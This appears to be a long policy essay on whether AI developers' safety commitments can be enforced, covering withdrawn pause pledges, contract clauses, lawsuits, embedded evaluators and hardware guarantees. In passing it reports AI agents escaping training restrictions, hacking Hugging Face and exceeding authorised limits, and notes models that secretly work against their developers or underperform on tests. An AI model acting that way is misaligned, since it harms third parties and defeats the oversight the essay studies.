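Anthropic's main argument was that the risk depends on what every developer does. It had hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but this hadn't happened. Anthropic said that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Futurism.

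Invented numbers help to test this argument. Suppose a careful developer has 40 per cent of the market and its rivals have the rest. The careful developer's models would cause 1 unit of risk if they served the whole market, and its rivals' models would cause 3. The total risk is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3, or 2.2. If the careful developer pauses, the total rises to 3 if all its customers go to rivals and falls to 1.8 if they all wait. In this example, pausing increases the total risk if more than a third of the customers switch.

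But the pledge applied only when Anthropic's protections were inadequate, and its models would then be less safe than usual. Suppose they cause 2.5 units in that case. The total without a pause is 2.8, and pausing reduces it unless more than five sixths of the customers switch. Anthropic's argument is therefore weakest in the situation for which it wrote the pledge. Anthropic also argues that a developer that falls behind loses influence over how others build AI. These numbers don't account for that effect.

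It isn't clear that Anthropic broke a promise. It withdrew the pledge openly, and these accounts don't describe a model that had already triggered it. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company could always revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have thought the commitments were more binding than that.

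Readers of the *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, argued over an earlier essay on if-then commitments in which companies say they will delay a model "if needed". One commenter thought it would be odd if "if needed" had meant only if rivals delayed too. But the essay also discussed escape clauses.

The change is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul commitment to hold back a model that stays too risky. That commitment makes no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic did publish its reasons, as the Seoul text requires when a company changes its approach. It is unclear whether that clause lets a company remove the promise to stop or only change how it carries the promise out, and nobody has the authority to decide.

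Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added a public safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for outside reviewers. Outsiders can see whether Anthropic has published a risk report more easily than they could have proved that it should have paused, but a report doesn't stop a dangerous model.

### Other companies have retreated too

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some now made pausing depend on what their competitors do. The institute is an advocacy group and its grades are the judgements of seven invited experts, but the revised policies are public.

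In the months before the index appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause advanced AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the institute, this support depended on several companies in several countries stopping together, on terms they could verify. None of the three offered to pause first or said what would trigger a pause.

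Google withdrew an older promise in a similar way. In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project, Google said it wouldn't develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in early 2025, citing competition and a complicated geopolitical situation. Wildeford, who recounts this, accepts that the change may have been justified, but says companies often make bold promises when the public is watching and drop them later.

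In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued that companies could violate their safety policies without serious consequences. A reader replied that breaking a promise hurts a company by making it look untrustworthy to its staff and to regulators, and may expose it to claims of deceptive advertising. Anthropic's experience lends some support to both views. It drew much criticism for dropping its pledge, but its shares rose above the offer price when it went public nine months later. Investors may not have cared about the pledge, or may have welcomed its removal.

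### When developers held back

Anthropic applied its safety policy when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had promised in that policy not to release a model it found too risky until it had put sufficient protections in place. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post that is otherwise critical of the company, reports that Anthropic's testers found the model might help novices build biological weapons, and that it became the first model to trigger the company's third level of protections. Anthropic acted on evidence that the model "may" be dangerous, without waiting for proof.

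OpenAI's precautionary treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex also followed its previously published rule against deploying a "high" risk model before sufficiently reducing the risks. The Midas Project's complaint was about other safeguards.

OpenAI then held back several times after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July:

- On 7 August, according to Reuters, it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level for cyber capabilities. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls.
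- On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).
- In September, after an agent in a training run got past internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, it said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India reported this.
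- On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes, requires safeguards during development for any model at the "critical" level, even if the company has no plans to release it. The August and September training pauses are consistent with that rule, but the rule doesn't mention pauses, and OpenAI decides which safeguards are sufficient. Outsiders therefore couldn't have used the framework to demand a two-week pause.

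OpenAI seems to have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra by choice, not because an earlier commitment required it. The version of its framework that METR compared in December 2025 tracked three risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that exceeds its instructions doesn't clearly fall under any of them. OpenAI signed the Accord, which includes a promise about models that access systems in unintended ways, the day after the news came out.

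These decisions probably cost OpenAI a lot, since it was delaying its most valuable products. But they are weak evidence that promises bind a company. OpenAI had received the letter from fifteen attorneys general before it announced any of these pauses. A model that ignores its limits could also have attacked someone else and led to more lawsuits. OpenAI may have acted out of concern for safety, fear of the law or ordinary commercial caution, all of which it would have had without a framework.

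### What separates the kept promises from the others?

Whether developers kept a promise may depend on how precise it was, whether outsiders could check it, how much the developer had to give up to keep it, and whether rivals had made it too. The table gives rough ratings for seven promises, including the two limits on military use that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon.

| Promise | Precise? | Could outsiders check it? | Cost | Had rivals made it? | Result |
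|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework by February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Low | Yes | 6 of 16 did so in full |
| Report what models can do | Fairly | Yes | Low | Yes | All 16 did so |
| Protect model weights | Fairly | Hardly | High | Yes | 5 of 16 published some evidence |
| Protect Claude Opus 4 before release | Fairly | Partly | Moderate | Some had | Kept |
| Pause without adequate safeguards (Anthropic) | No | Hardly | Very high | Some had | Withdrawn |
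| No AI for weapons or surveillance (Google) | Fairly | Partly | Rising | Some had | Withdrawn |
| Two limits on military use (Anthropic) | Fairly | Partly | Very high | Only in a weaker form | Kept |

Most of the table is consistent with companies keeping the commitments that did least harm to their business. They published what their models could do, which also helps to sell them, and withdrew promises that might have stopped them from competing. The exception is Anthropic's limits on military use, which it kept at a possible cost of billions of dollars in the same week that it dropped its pledge to pause. One difference is that the Pentagon made a specific request that Anthropic could refuse, whereas a pause would have required Anthropic to decide that its own safeguards had failed. Its leaders may also have cared more about the military limits.

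Wang and colleagues gave points only for published evidence, so a promise that is hard to observe would score badly even if every company had kept it. Their study therefore can't show that companies are more likely to keep promises that outsiders can check. The Seoul deadline is better evidence, because outsiders could see exactly which companies had missed it. It suggests that being able to check a promise helps but isn't enough. Mistral's failure to publish a framework has been visible for almost two years, and the company hasn't suffered much for it.

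Precision in a commitment probably matters mostly because it makes the commitment easier to check. Companies could argue for years about whether they had "empowered" their safety teams, but there is little room to dispute whether a document existed on 10 February.

All four of the leading developers that had pledged to pause unilaterally retreated from that pledge. Each company's retreat gives the others another reason to follow, much as in the game between two developers. A promise that rivals share should be easier to keep, because no company falls behind the others by keeping it, but sharing it doesn't help much if the companies can't tell whether the others mean it.

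Seven cases can't support much more than this. Even four present-or-absent features can combine in 16 ways, so most combinations don't occur in the table. The features also overlap, since promises that are easy to keep tend to be the ones that outsiders can check. Three of the seven cases come from Anthropic and may reflect the people who run it. Publicity also distorts the sample. Reporters write about promises that companies break, and companies publicise the ones they sacrifice something to keep, so a promise that a developer quietly kept for years is unlikely to appear in any list.

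### Should developers be free to change their promises?

Developers can reasonably reply that they need to be able to revise safety policies as people learn more about the risks. A company might promise in 2024 to restrict any model that passes a certain biology exam, then discover that models can pass it without being any use in a laboratory. Holding the company to the exam would waste effort that it could put into a better test. Voluntary commitments are also meant partly as prototypes for regulation, and they can serve that purpose only if companies can drop rules that prove unworkable.

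The reply is more convincing for changes to a test than for the removal of a duty to stop. If Anthropic had found that its models were less dangerous than it feared, it could have raised the threshold for a pause and published the evidence. But its stated reasons for removing the duty were mainly about its competitors. It had learned something about them too, since in 2023 it could still hope that they would adopt similar rules. However, outsiders who relied on the pledge were worried about what Anthropic's own model might do, and that model is no safer because a competitor is reckless.

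Anthropic could have avoided some of the trouble by stating prominently in 2023 that it would pause only if its rivals did. The commitment would have impressed fewer people, but people would have understood its limits.

Frequent changes are a problem even when each one is sensible. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. The first four covered the period until February 2026, and the other five have appeared since. A hospital that chose Claude in January 2026 because of the policy would have had to reread it five times by December to know what Anthropic was still promising.

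## What can make a commitment enforceable?

A hospital that relies on a developer's published policy has to reread it after every revision. It can avoid some of this work by putting the promises it cares about into its own contract, because the developer can't change the contract on its own. But a vague promise, such as "We will test our models thoroughly before release," stays vague when the hospital copies it into a contract.

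### Turning a vague promise into a clause

Suppose a developer promises a hospital that it will test a model thoroughly, and the model later recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. The developer can say that it tested the model for three weeks, and the hospital can reply that this wasn't thorough. A judge would have to guess what they had both meant.

The hospital should first specify the test. The model might have to answer 400 questions about drug doses with no more than four dangerous errors, then resist 200 attempts to make it reveal patient records. This settles how much testing is required, although the two sides may still have chosen a weak test or too few attempts.

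The clause also has to specify which model it covers. If it requires testing the exact version the hospital will use, with the same instructions and filters, the developer can't test a cautious version in January and deliver a different one in March. The clause also needs a clearer deadline than "before release", since developers often give partners a model months before the public gets it. The hospital could say "before any member of staff uses it with patients". A regulator worried about models escaping during testing, like the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack, would need to set an earlier deadline.

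Naming the assessor prevents a dispute over whether the developer's own staff count as assessors, and stops the developer from replacing a strict assessor with a lenient one. A hospital can borrow its criteria for choosing an assessor from the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The letter says developers shouldn't own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings.

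If the report has a fixed due date, the developer can't claim for months that testing is still under way. The hospital should also specify the evidence: the full results, the version number and a list of anything the assessor couldn't examine. If the assessor sends all this to both sides at the same time, they won't later disagree about whether the developer left something out of a summary.

The hospital should not count failing the test as a breach, because the developer would then push for an easy test. It's better to treat a failure as a reason not to buy the model, and to penalise the developer for a missing report or an untested change. The clause should also state the remedy, so that nobody has to work out afterwards what the hospital is owed for a late report.

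The result might read:

> The Assessor will run the tests in Schedule A on the version of the model that the Hospital will use, and will send its full report to both parties by 1 March. The Hospital need not install or pay for the model until it has a report showing that the model met the pass marks. If the report is late, the Developer will pay the Hospital $5,000 for each day of delay, unless the Hospital or the Assessor caused it. After 30 days of delay, the Hospital may end the contract. The Developer will not supply a changed version until the Assessor has repeated the tests.

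The schedule would name the assessor and describe the kinds of question, but the assessor would keep the questions themselves secret. Two pharmacists may still disagree about whether an error was dangerous, for example, so the schedule should say who settles disputes.

### The legal routes

The hospital can enforce the commitment through the contract, but a regulator or an investor has to rely on other law. The table describes the usual position in the United States.

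| Route | Who can use it | What they must show | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to perform | The customer | The condition hasn't happened | No lawsuit needed |
| Termination | The customer | A serious breach, or one that the contract lists as grounds for leaving | Days or weeks, after any notice period |
| Agreed damages | The customer | A breach | Often a year or more if the developer contests it |
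| Injunction | The customer, or someone with another legal claim | A legal violation, and harm that money can't repair | Days or weeks for a temporary order, often years for a final one |
| Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act | The FTC | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important to them | Often years |
| State consumer law | The attorney general and, in many states, consumers | Roughly the same, but consumers usually have to show a loss | Often years |
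| Securities fraud law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | An important false statement, usually made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show that it caused them a loss | Often several years |

If a contract requires a safety report before installation, the hospital's easiest remedy is to refuse to proceed without it, because the hospital keeps its money and the developer has to decide whether to sue. Courts can be strict about such conditions. In *Oppenheimer v. Oppenheim* (1995), a deal depended on one company receiving a landlord's written consent by a set date. The company was told by telephone that the landlord had consented, but the written consent arrived late, and New York's highest court held that the condition had failed. However, a hospital that installs the model without waiting for the report may lose the right to insist on it.

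Termination is riskier because the hospital itself breaks the contract if it leaves over a breach that a judge later considers minor. The 30-day limit in the sample clause is meant to avoid this.

Agreed damages save the hospital from proving its loss, but American courts won't enforce a sum they regard as a penalty. The sum has to be a reasonable estimate of the harm, which may be too little to deter cheating. Suppose the developer saves $200,000 by secretly skipping a repeat test, and the hospital catches half of such breaches. Only a payment above $400,000 would make skipping the test unprofitable. If the hospital's likely loss is $150,000, a court might refuse to enforce a payment that large. The hospital could instead agree to a lower base price plus a bonus for each report delivered on time, although a judge may look at whether withholding the bonus is really a penalty.

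An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, but her full ruling took another five months. Federal judges have to state in reasonable detail what an injunction requires, so they can't order a developer to be "thorough". The sample clause would give them something specific to order. The hospital may rarely need an injunction, since it can switch the model off itself, but it might want one to stop the developer from deleting test records.

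### When the promise was public

The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone, so a developer may break the law if it states on its website that outsiders test every model and they don't. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because the company may have meant it at the time. It's also hard to call a change deceptive if the company announced it, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge to pause.

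The FTC's first case against a company often produces an order without a fine. In 2021 the Supreme Court also limited the agency's power to recover money for consumers. Breaking an existing order can cost a company much more. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 privacy order. The 2012 order made that penalty possible, but the penalty came seven years later, which would be a long delay if the problem were a dangerous model.

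California's lawsuit against OpenAI more directly tests whether a developer is bound by safety statements it never put in a contract. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in environments strong enough to contain its models. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. These claims are specific enough for a court to compare with OpenAI's records, but no court has ruled on them yet.

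Companies that sell shares have another reason to be accurate. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after fatal crashes, it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, faces similar risks. If its registration documents contained an important falsehood, investors who can trace their shares to the public offering don't need to prove intent. But judges often dismiss claims about general statements, such as a company's commitment to ethics, because no sensible investor would rely on such statements.

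Securities law also protects investors rather than the people safety commitments are meant to protect. If a developer skips a safety test and its profits rise, its investors have lost nothing. If the model later harms a hospital's patients, any damages for securities fraud go to shareholders, not the patients.

### Can strangers rely on a promise?

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September 2026. It wants an injunction to stop OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission, and says that as far as it knows no AI has hacked it, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). The case doesn't test whether a commitment is enforceable, because it isn't about a promise. Nor is it a class action seeking damages for a group of victims.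 LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to act after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't sue.

California's unfair competition law lets a private party sue only if it has lost money or property. LASST says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the attack, as The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court allowed a suit on similar grounds, holding that an organisation could sue after spending staff time responding to a practice that threatened its mission. The spending had to be separate from the cost of the lawsuit, which may be hard for LASST to show because litigation is part of its work.

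LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST also relies on a state law, in force since January 2026, that bars a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and the court appears not to have ruled by early December. If LASST wins, other groups may be able to challenge illegal conduct that didn't directly harm them. But the computer crime law applies whether or not OpenAI promised to be careful, so the ruling probably wouldn't show whether outsiders can enforce a safety pledge.

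Four other nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same consumer law, and the plaintiffs, like LASST, are asking for an injunction. They will also have to show that they lost something.

Customers are in a better position to complain about a false assurance. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users who say OpenAI misled them about the privacy of their conversations. The case is unrelated to Hugging Face, but the plaintiffs can say that OpenAI made the statements to people like them.

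Someone outside a contract can sometimes enforce it if the parties meant to benefit that person. A hospital buying a model could have its contract name patients as intended beneficiaries, though the developer would probably want a higher price. Outsiders have a harder time enforcing government contracts. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court wouldn't let a county sue drug makers for breaking pricing agreements with the federal government, even though the agreements helped the county's clinics. Even without a contract, someone who reasonably relied on a promise may have a claim. A hospital could argue that it chose a model because of the developer's published pledge, but its case would be weak if the pledge allowed for revision.

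Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails that a third party has approved, according to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*. If the court agreed, OpenAI would need outside approval of its guardrails before developing new models, although no statute requires it. The judge would still have to decide who could give the approval and what counted as a guardrail.

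### Stopping harm before it happens

Most of these remedies involve paying someone afterwards. That works reasonably well for a late report, but not for a death or for stolen model weights, which nobody can recall once thieves have copied them.

A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer expects to lose only $500 million. A developer that cared only about money wouldn't buy a $1 billion safeguard that removed the danger, even though society as a whole would gain from it. Raising the damages doesn't help, because the company would already lose everything.

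Staged access can reveal some problems while they are small. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in every 10,000 uses, and each person uses it 20 times a day. The first mistake should appear in about five days with 100 users, whereas a million users would encounter about 2,000 mistakes on the first day. The contract could keep the model with the smaller group until the assessor has examined a month of results. However, staged access gives little protection if a single mistake could be catastrophic, and none once the developer has published the weights.

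A right to suspend a model is useful only if somebody can exercise it quickly. California alleges that OpenAI noticed within minutes that an agent had escaped during a training run on 20 September, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). A better arrangement would stop the run automatically and let a person restart it. A hospital has to be more careful, because stopping a scan-reading model after a false alarm could delay treatment. Its contract should also specify what staff will use instead.

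The developer can also place money with a third party at the start. Under a standby letter of credit, for example, a bank might agree to pay the hospital $150,000 if the assessor certifies that no report arrived by the deadline. The bank checks only whether the documents match the terms, so the hospital doesn't have to win a lawsuit first. This makes payment more certain, but the money still arrives after the breach.

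Software customers sometimes arrange for a neutral company, called an escrow agent, to hold a supplier's source code and release it if the supplier goes out of business. If an agent held a copy of an AI model, a hospital that relied on the model could keep running after leaving the developer, which would make its threat to leave more credible. But every extra copy gives thieves another target, and the hospital might have to run the model without the developer's monitoring. It may be safer for the agent to hold a digital key that the hospital's computers need to run a new version. The agent would release the key only after receiving the assessor's report, so an untested version wouldn't start.

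### How outsiders find out about a breach

The value of an audit depends on which records the auditor can see. Suppose a developer carried out 200 test runs and broke its own safety rules in 10 of them. An auditor who checks 10 runs at random has about a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, and one who checks 50 has about a 95 per cent chance. If the developer chooses which runs to show, the auditor may never find any. The right to choose the sample is therefore worth negotiating for, even if it means accepting fewer visits.

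Incident reporting is cheaper, but it depends on the developer noticing an incident and being willing to reveal it. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by the time California sued, but had told investigators about more than 80. A customer relying on the public list would have known about roughly a third of them at most. After the attack, OpenAI said in a new disclosure framework that it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain" (Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*).

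California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A contract can require faster notice and cover smaller incidents. The deadline should run from the moment any employee learns of the problem, since otherwise a company can spend weeks deciding whether it has discovered an incident.

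Employees often know about problems that never appear in incident reports. SB 53 protects some of them, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage serious risks, when they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. An engineer on another team might have to rely on general whistleblower law, which usually covers illegal conduct and may not cover a broken voluntary promise. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases, which gives employees of a company that sells shares a reason to report false statements it makes to investors.

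Company agreements can discourage people from speaking out. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit terms under which former employees could have lost vested shares for criticising it. A customer could ask a developer to promise not to use confidentiality agreements against anyone who reports a breach to the customer or a regulator. An honest developer gives up very little by agreeing, although the clause would need to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety.

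### What happened to the embedded evaluators?

An embedded evaluator is an independent assessor who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Such an evaluator could combine an auditor's independence with some of an employee's knowledge. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee level" access.

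Anthropic announced its first arrangement six days later. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The AI Evaluator Forum published its letter on the same day. An investment partnership of this size seems to conflict with the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant business with the developer, although it is hard to see who else would pay for evaluators on this scale.

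The agreement with METR was closer to the original pledge. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic seems to have become more flexible during the talks, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

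OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo and METR have published enough about their terms to compare the two companies' arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| What they can see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
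| What they can't see | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Internal Slack messages |
| Company's control over reports | No veto, but it can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Evaluator's response | Can publicly question a redaction | Can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions |

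Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company's intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, so readers may learn that evidence is missing without learning what it is.

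Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the evaluators' narrow access, saying that none of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators can ask to speak to employees whom the company hasn't approved in advance.

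The agreements still give outsiders access to important material. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within it. Goodfire's work is less like an audit, because its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He thinks it may satisfy the Accord, which promised less.

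Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights than METR. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report on chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. An outside party that asks only for an "embedded evaluator" could therefore get one who can't publish without permission. The party should also ask which records the evaluator can open and who controls the report.

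Neither company's announced terms let an evaluator stop a release. A customer can fill this gap by making its purchase depend on the evaluator's report, as in the sample clause. The evaluator would then need permission to share enough of its findings with the customer.

### Hardware that could hold its owner to a rule

Disabling a chip enforces a commitment immediately, whereas people can ignore a contract while they wait for a lawsuit. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a small "guarantee processor" to each AI chip, or to a group of them. It would sit between the chip and the outside world, with access to the data and instructions going in and out. A tamper-proof case would enclose both the AI chip and the guarantee processor.

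Suppose a developer promises not to train a model above a certain size for six months unless the model passes an automated safety test. The guarantee processors would keep a shared count of calculations across all the chips in the training run. When the count reached the limit, they would stop the run unless they received a signed test result. They could also show outsiders that the developer had stayed below the limit without revealing the exact count or the model's design.

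This binds the developer only if the developer can't change the rule alone. The design lets anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states control the rules, so a developer could share control with two independent assessors and require all three to approve any change before the six months were over. The chips might also stop working unless their firmware (built-in software) is updated every three months, so a developer couldn't keep using an old version with a known weakness. But whoever approves the updates could shut down a data centre by withholding one, so the developer would want limits on that power.

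If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secrets, including the key it uses to sign its claims, so outsiders would no longer trust its reports. The owner could also have the device destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it.

Much of this had not been built when Petrie and colleagues published their proposal in April 2025. They were confident that some version was feasible, but expected early versions to be less secure and support simpler rules. The case would have to resist attackers with the resources of a government, and outsiders would need to monitor the factories to prevent anyone from adding a hidden weakness. The privacy features on AI chips at the time didn't yet cover work spread across several chips, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

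Better hardware wouldn't solve the problem of choosing a test. Petrie and colleagues say that designing tests that still work when a developer trains its model to underperform is a very difficult open problem. A developer could also train on ordinary chips without a guarantee processor, unless outsiders knew where all its chips were. For now, hardware is more promising for enforcing commitments about quantities, such as the amount of computing power in a training run, than for enforcing a commitment to be careful.

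### Promises in a company's charter

A developer can usually change its safety policy without asking its shareholders. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety protections by the time it reached the third. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* reports that when the company released its first model at the third level in May 2025, a spokesperson called the 2023 version of the policy "outdated" and pointed to a revision from October 2024. Anthropic later said that it had defined capability thresholds for the fourth level, but the original promise also included tests for warning signs.

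A promise in a company's charter is harder to remove than one in its bylaws. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the board normally has to propose a charter amendment and holders of a majority of the voting shares have to approve it. The charter can require a larger majority or the consent of a particular group of shareholders. Many charters let the board amend the bylaws alone. An outside party that wants a lasting commitment should check which document contains it and who controls the votes, since a founder with most of the voting shares may be able to change either one.

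Outsiders usually can't sue to enforce a company's charter. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public purpose against shareholders' profits, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty. Because Anthropic is listed, shareholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A large hospital group could afford to buy that much stock, but it probably wouldn't win, because judges accept directors' decisions if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and acted within reason.

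Rules about who chooses the directors may matter more. Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' agreement. This protects the company from trustees who behave badly, but it could also let determined investors weaken the trust.

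A board's legal power can also be hard to use. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The safety committee that Delaware and California later secured could face similar pressure if it blocked a valuable model. Its members would need support from employees and investors as well as the legal right to block a release.

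A customer can give them some of that support through its own contract. The hospital could require notice of any change to the committee's powers and the right to leave without paying a penalty. The company's directors would then have to consider the sales they could lose before they weakened the committee.

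## How do preconditions for a company differ from preconditions for a state?

If a developer breaks its contract with a hospital, the hospital can ask a court to make the developer pay. A government that breaks a promise to another government rarely faces a court with that power. Companies are therefore usually easier to bind than states. But a developer also answers to its home government, which can stop it from keeping a promise or letting foreigners check whether it has.

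### Why states find it hard to trust each other

Political scientists use "anarchy" to mean that no authority stands above states and enforces their agreements. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argues that anarchy alone doesn't explain why states fight. War brings losses to both sides, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to reach one. Each side knows more about its own strength and determination than the other does, and has reason to exaggerate them. And one side may be unable to promise credibly that it will stick to the deal, especially if it is getting stronger.

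Suppose North and South both claim land worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. North has an 80 per cent chance of winning today, so fighting is worth 70 to North and 10 to South. Both would prefer any split that gives North between 70 and 90 over a war. But South is building a weapon that will soon cut North's chance of winning to 40 per cent. Fighting will then be worth 50 to South, so South will demand at least 50, even if it agreed to less earlier. That would leave North with 50 at most, so North may fight now for 70. South would be willing to promise not to use its new strength, but North has no reason to believe that promise.

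*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the LessWrong forum, applies this argument to states racing to build AI that far exceeds human abilities. It claims that the commitment problem adds to a significant risk that one state will attack before its rival builds such AI. A safety agreement faces a milder version of the same problem. The leading state worries about what its rival will do after catching up, and the rival suspects that the agreement is meant to keep it behind.

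A hospital also loses bargaining power after it signs a contract, but unlike North, it can ask a judge to enforce the protections it wrote into that contract.

States keep many agreements, mostly because they expect to need each other again. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) divides cooperation into two linked problems, bargaining over the terms and then enforcing them. If states expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement gets easier, because a state that cheats loses years of cooperation. But they also bargain harder, because they will live with the terms for longer.

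A government negotiating a treaty that could last for decades has much more reason to hold out for better terms than a customer negotiating a three-year software contract. Suppose an agreement would give one state benefits worth 6 a year and the other 4. A state that holds out for the 6 for a year gets nothing that year, but the other may give in. If they have only three years left to cooperate, holding out gains nothing even if the other side is certain to give in. With 21 years left, holding out is worthwhile if the chance that the other side gives in is better than one in ten.

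Punishing a cheater is also harder for a state. Without a court, it usually has to punish the cheater itself, by cutting trade or abandoning its own side of the deal, and this hurts it too. So it may threaten a penalty and then decide not to impose it, like the hospital that would rather buy an unsafe model than go without.

In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal ask why states make some agreements binding and leave others loose. They compare agreements by how far they legally oblige states, how precise they are, and whether they give a third party the power to interpret them. A binding agreement discourages cheating, because a state that breaks it damages its reputation and may face opposition from its own courts and legislature. But it takes longer to negotiate, and the state gives up some control over its own affairs. Loose agreements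 suit governments that don't yet understand a problem well, or that can't agree on much but want to start somewhere.

### The demand that Iran stop enriching uranium first

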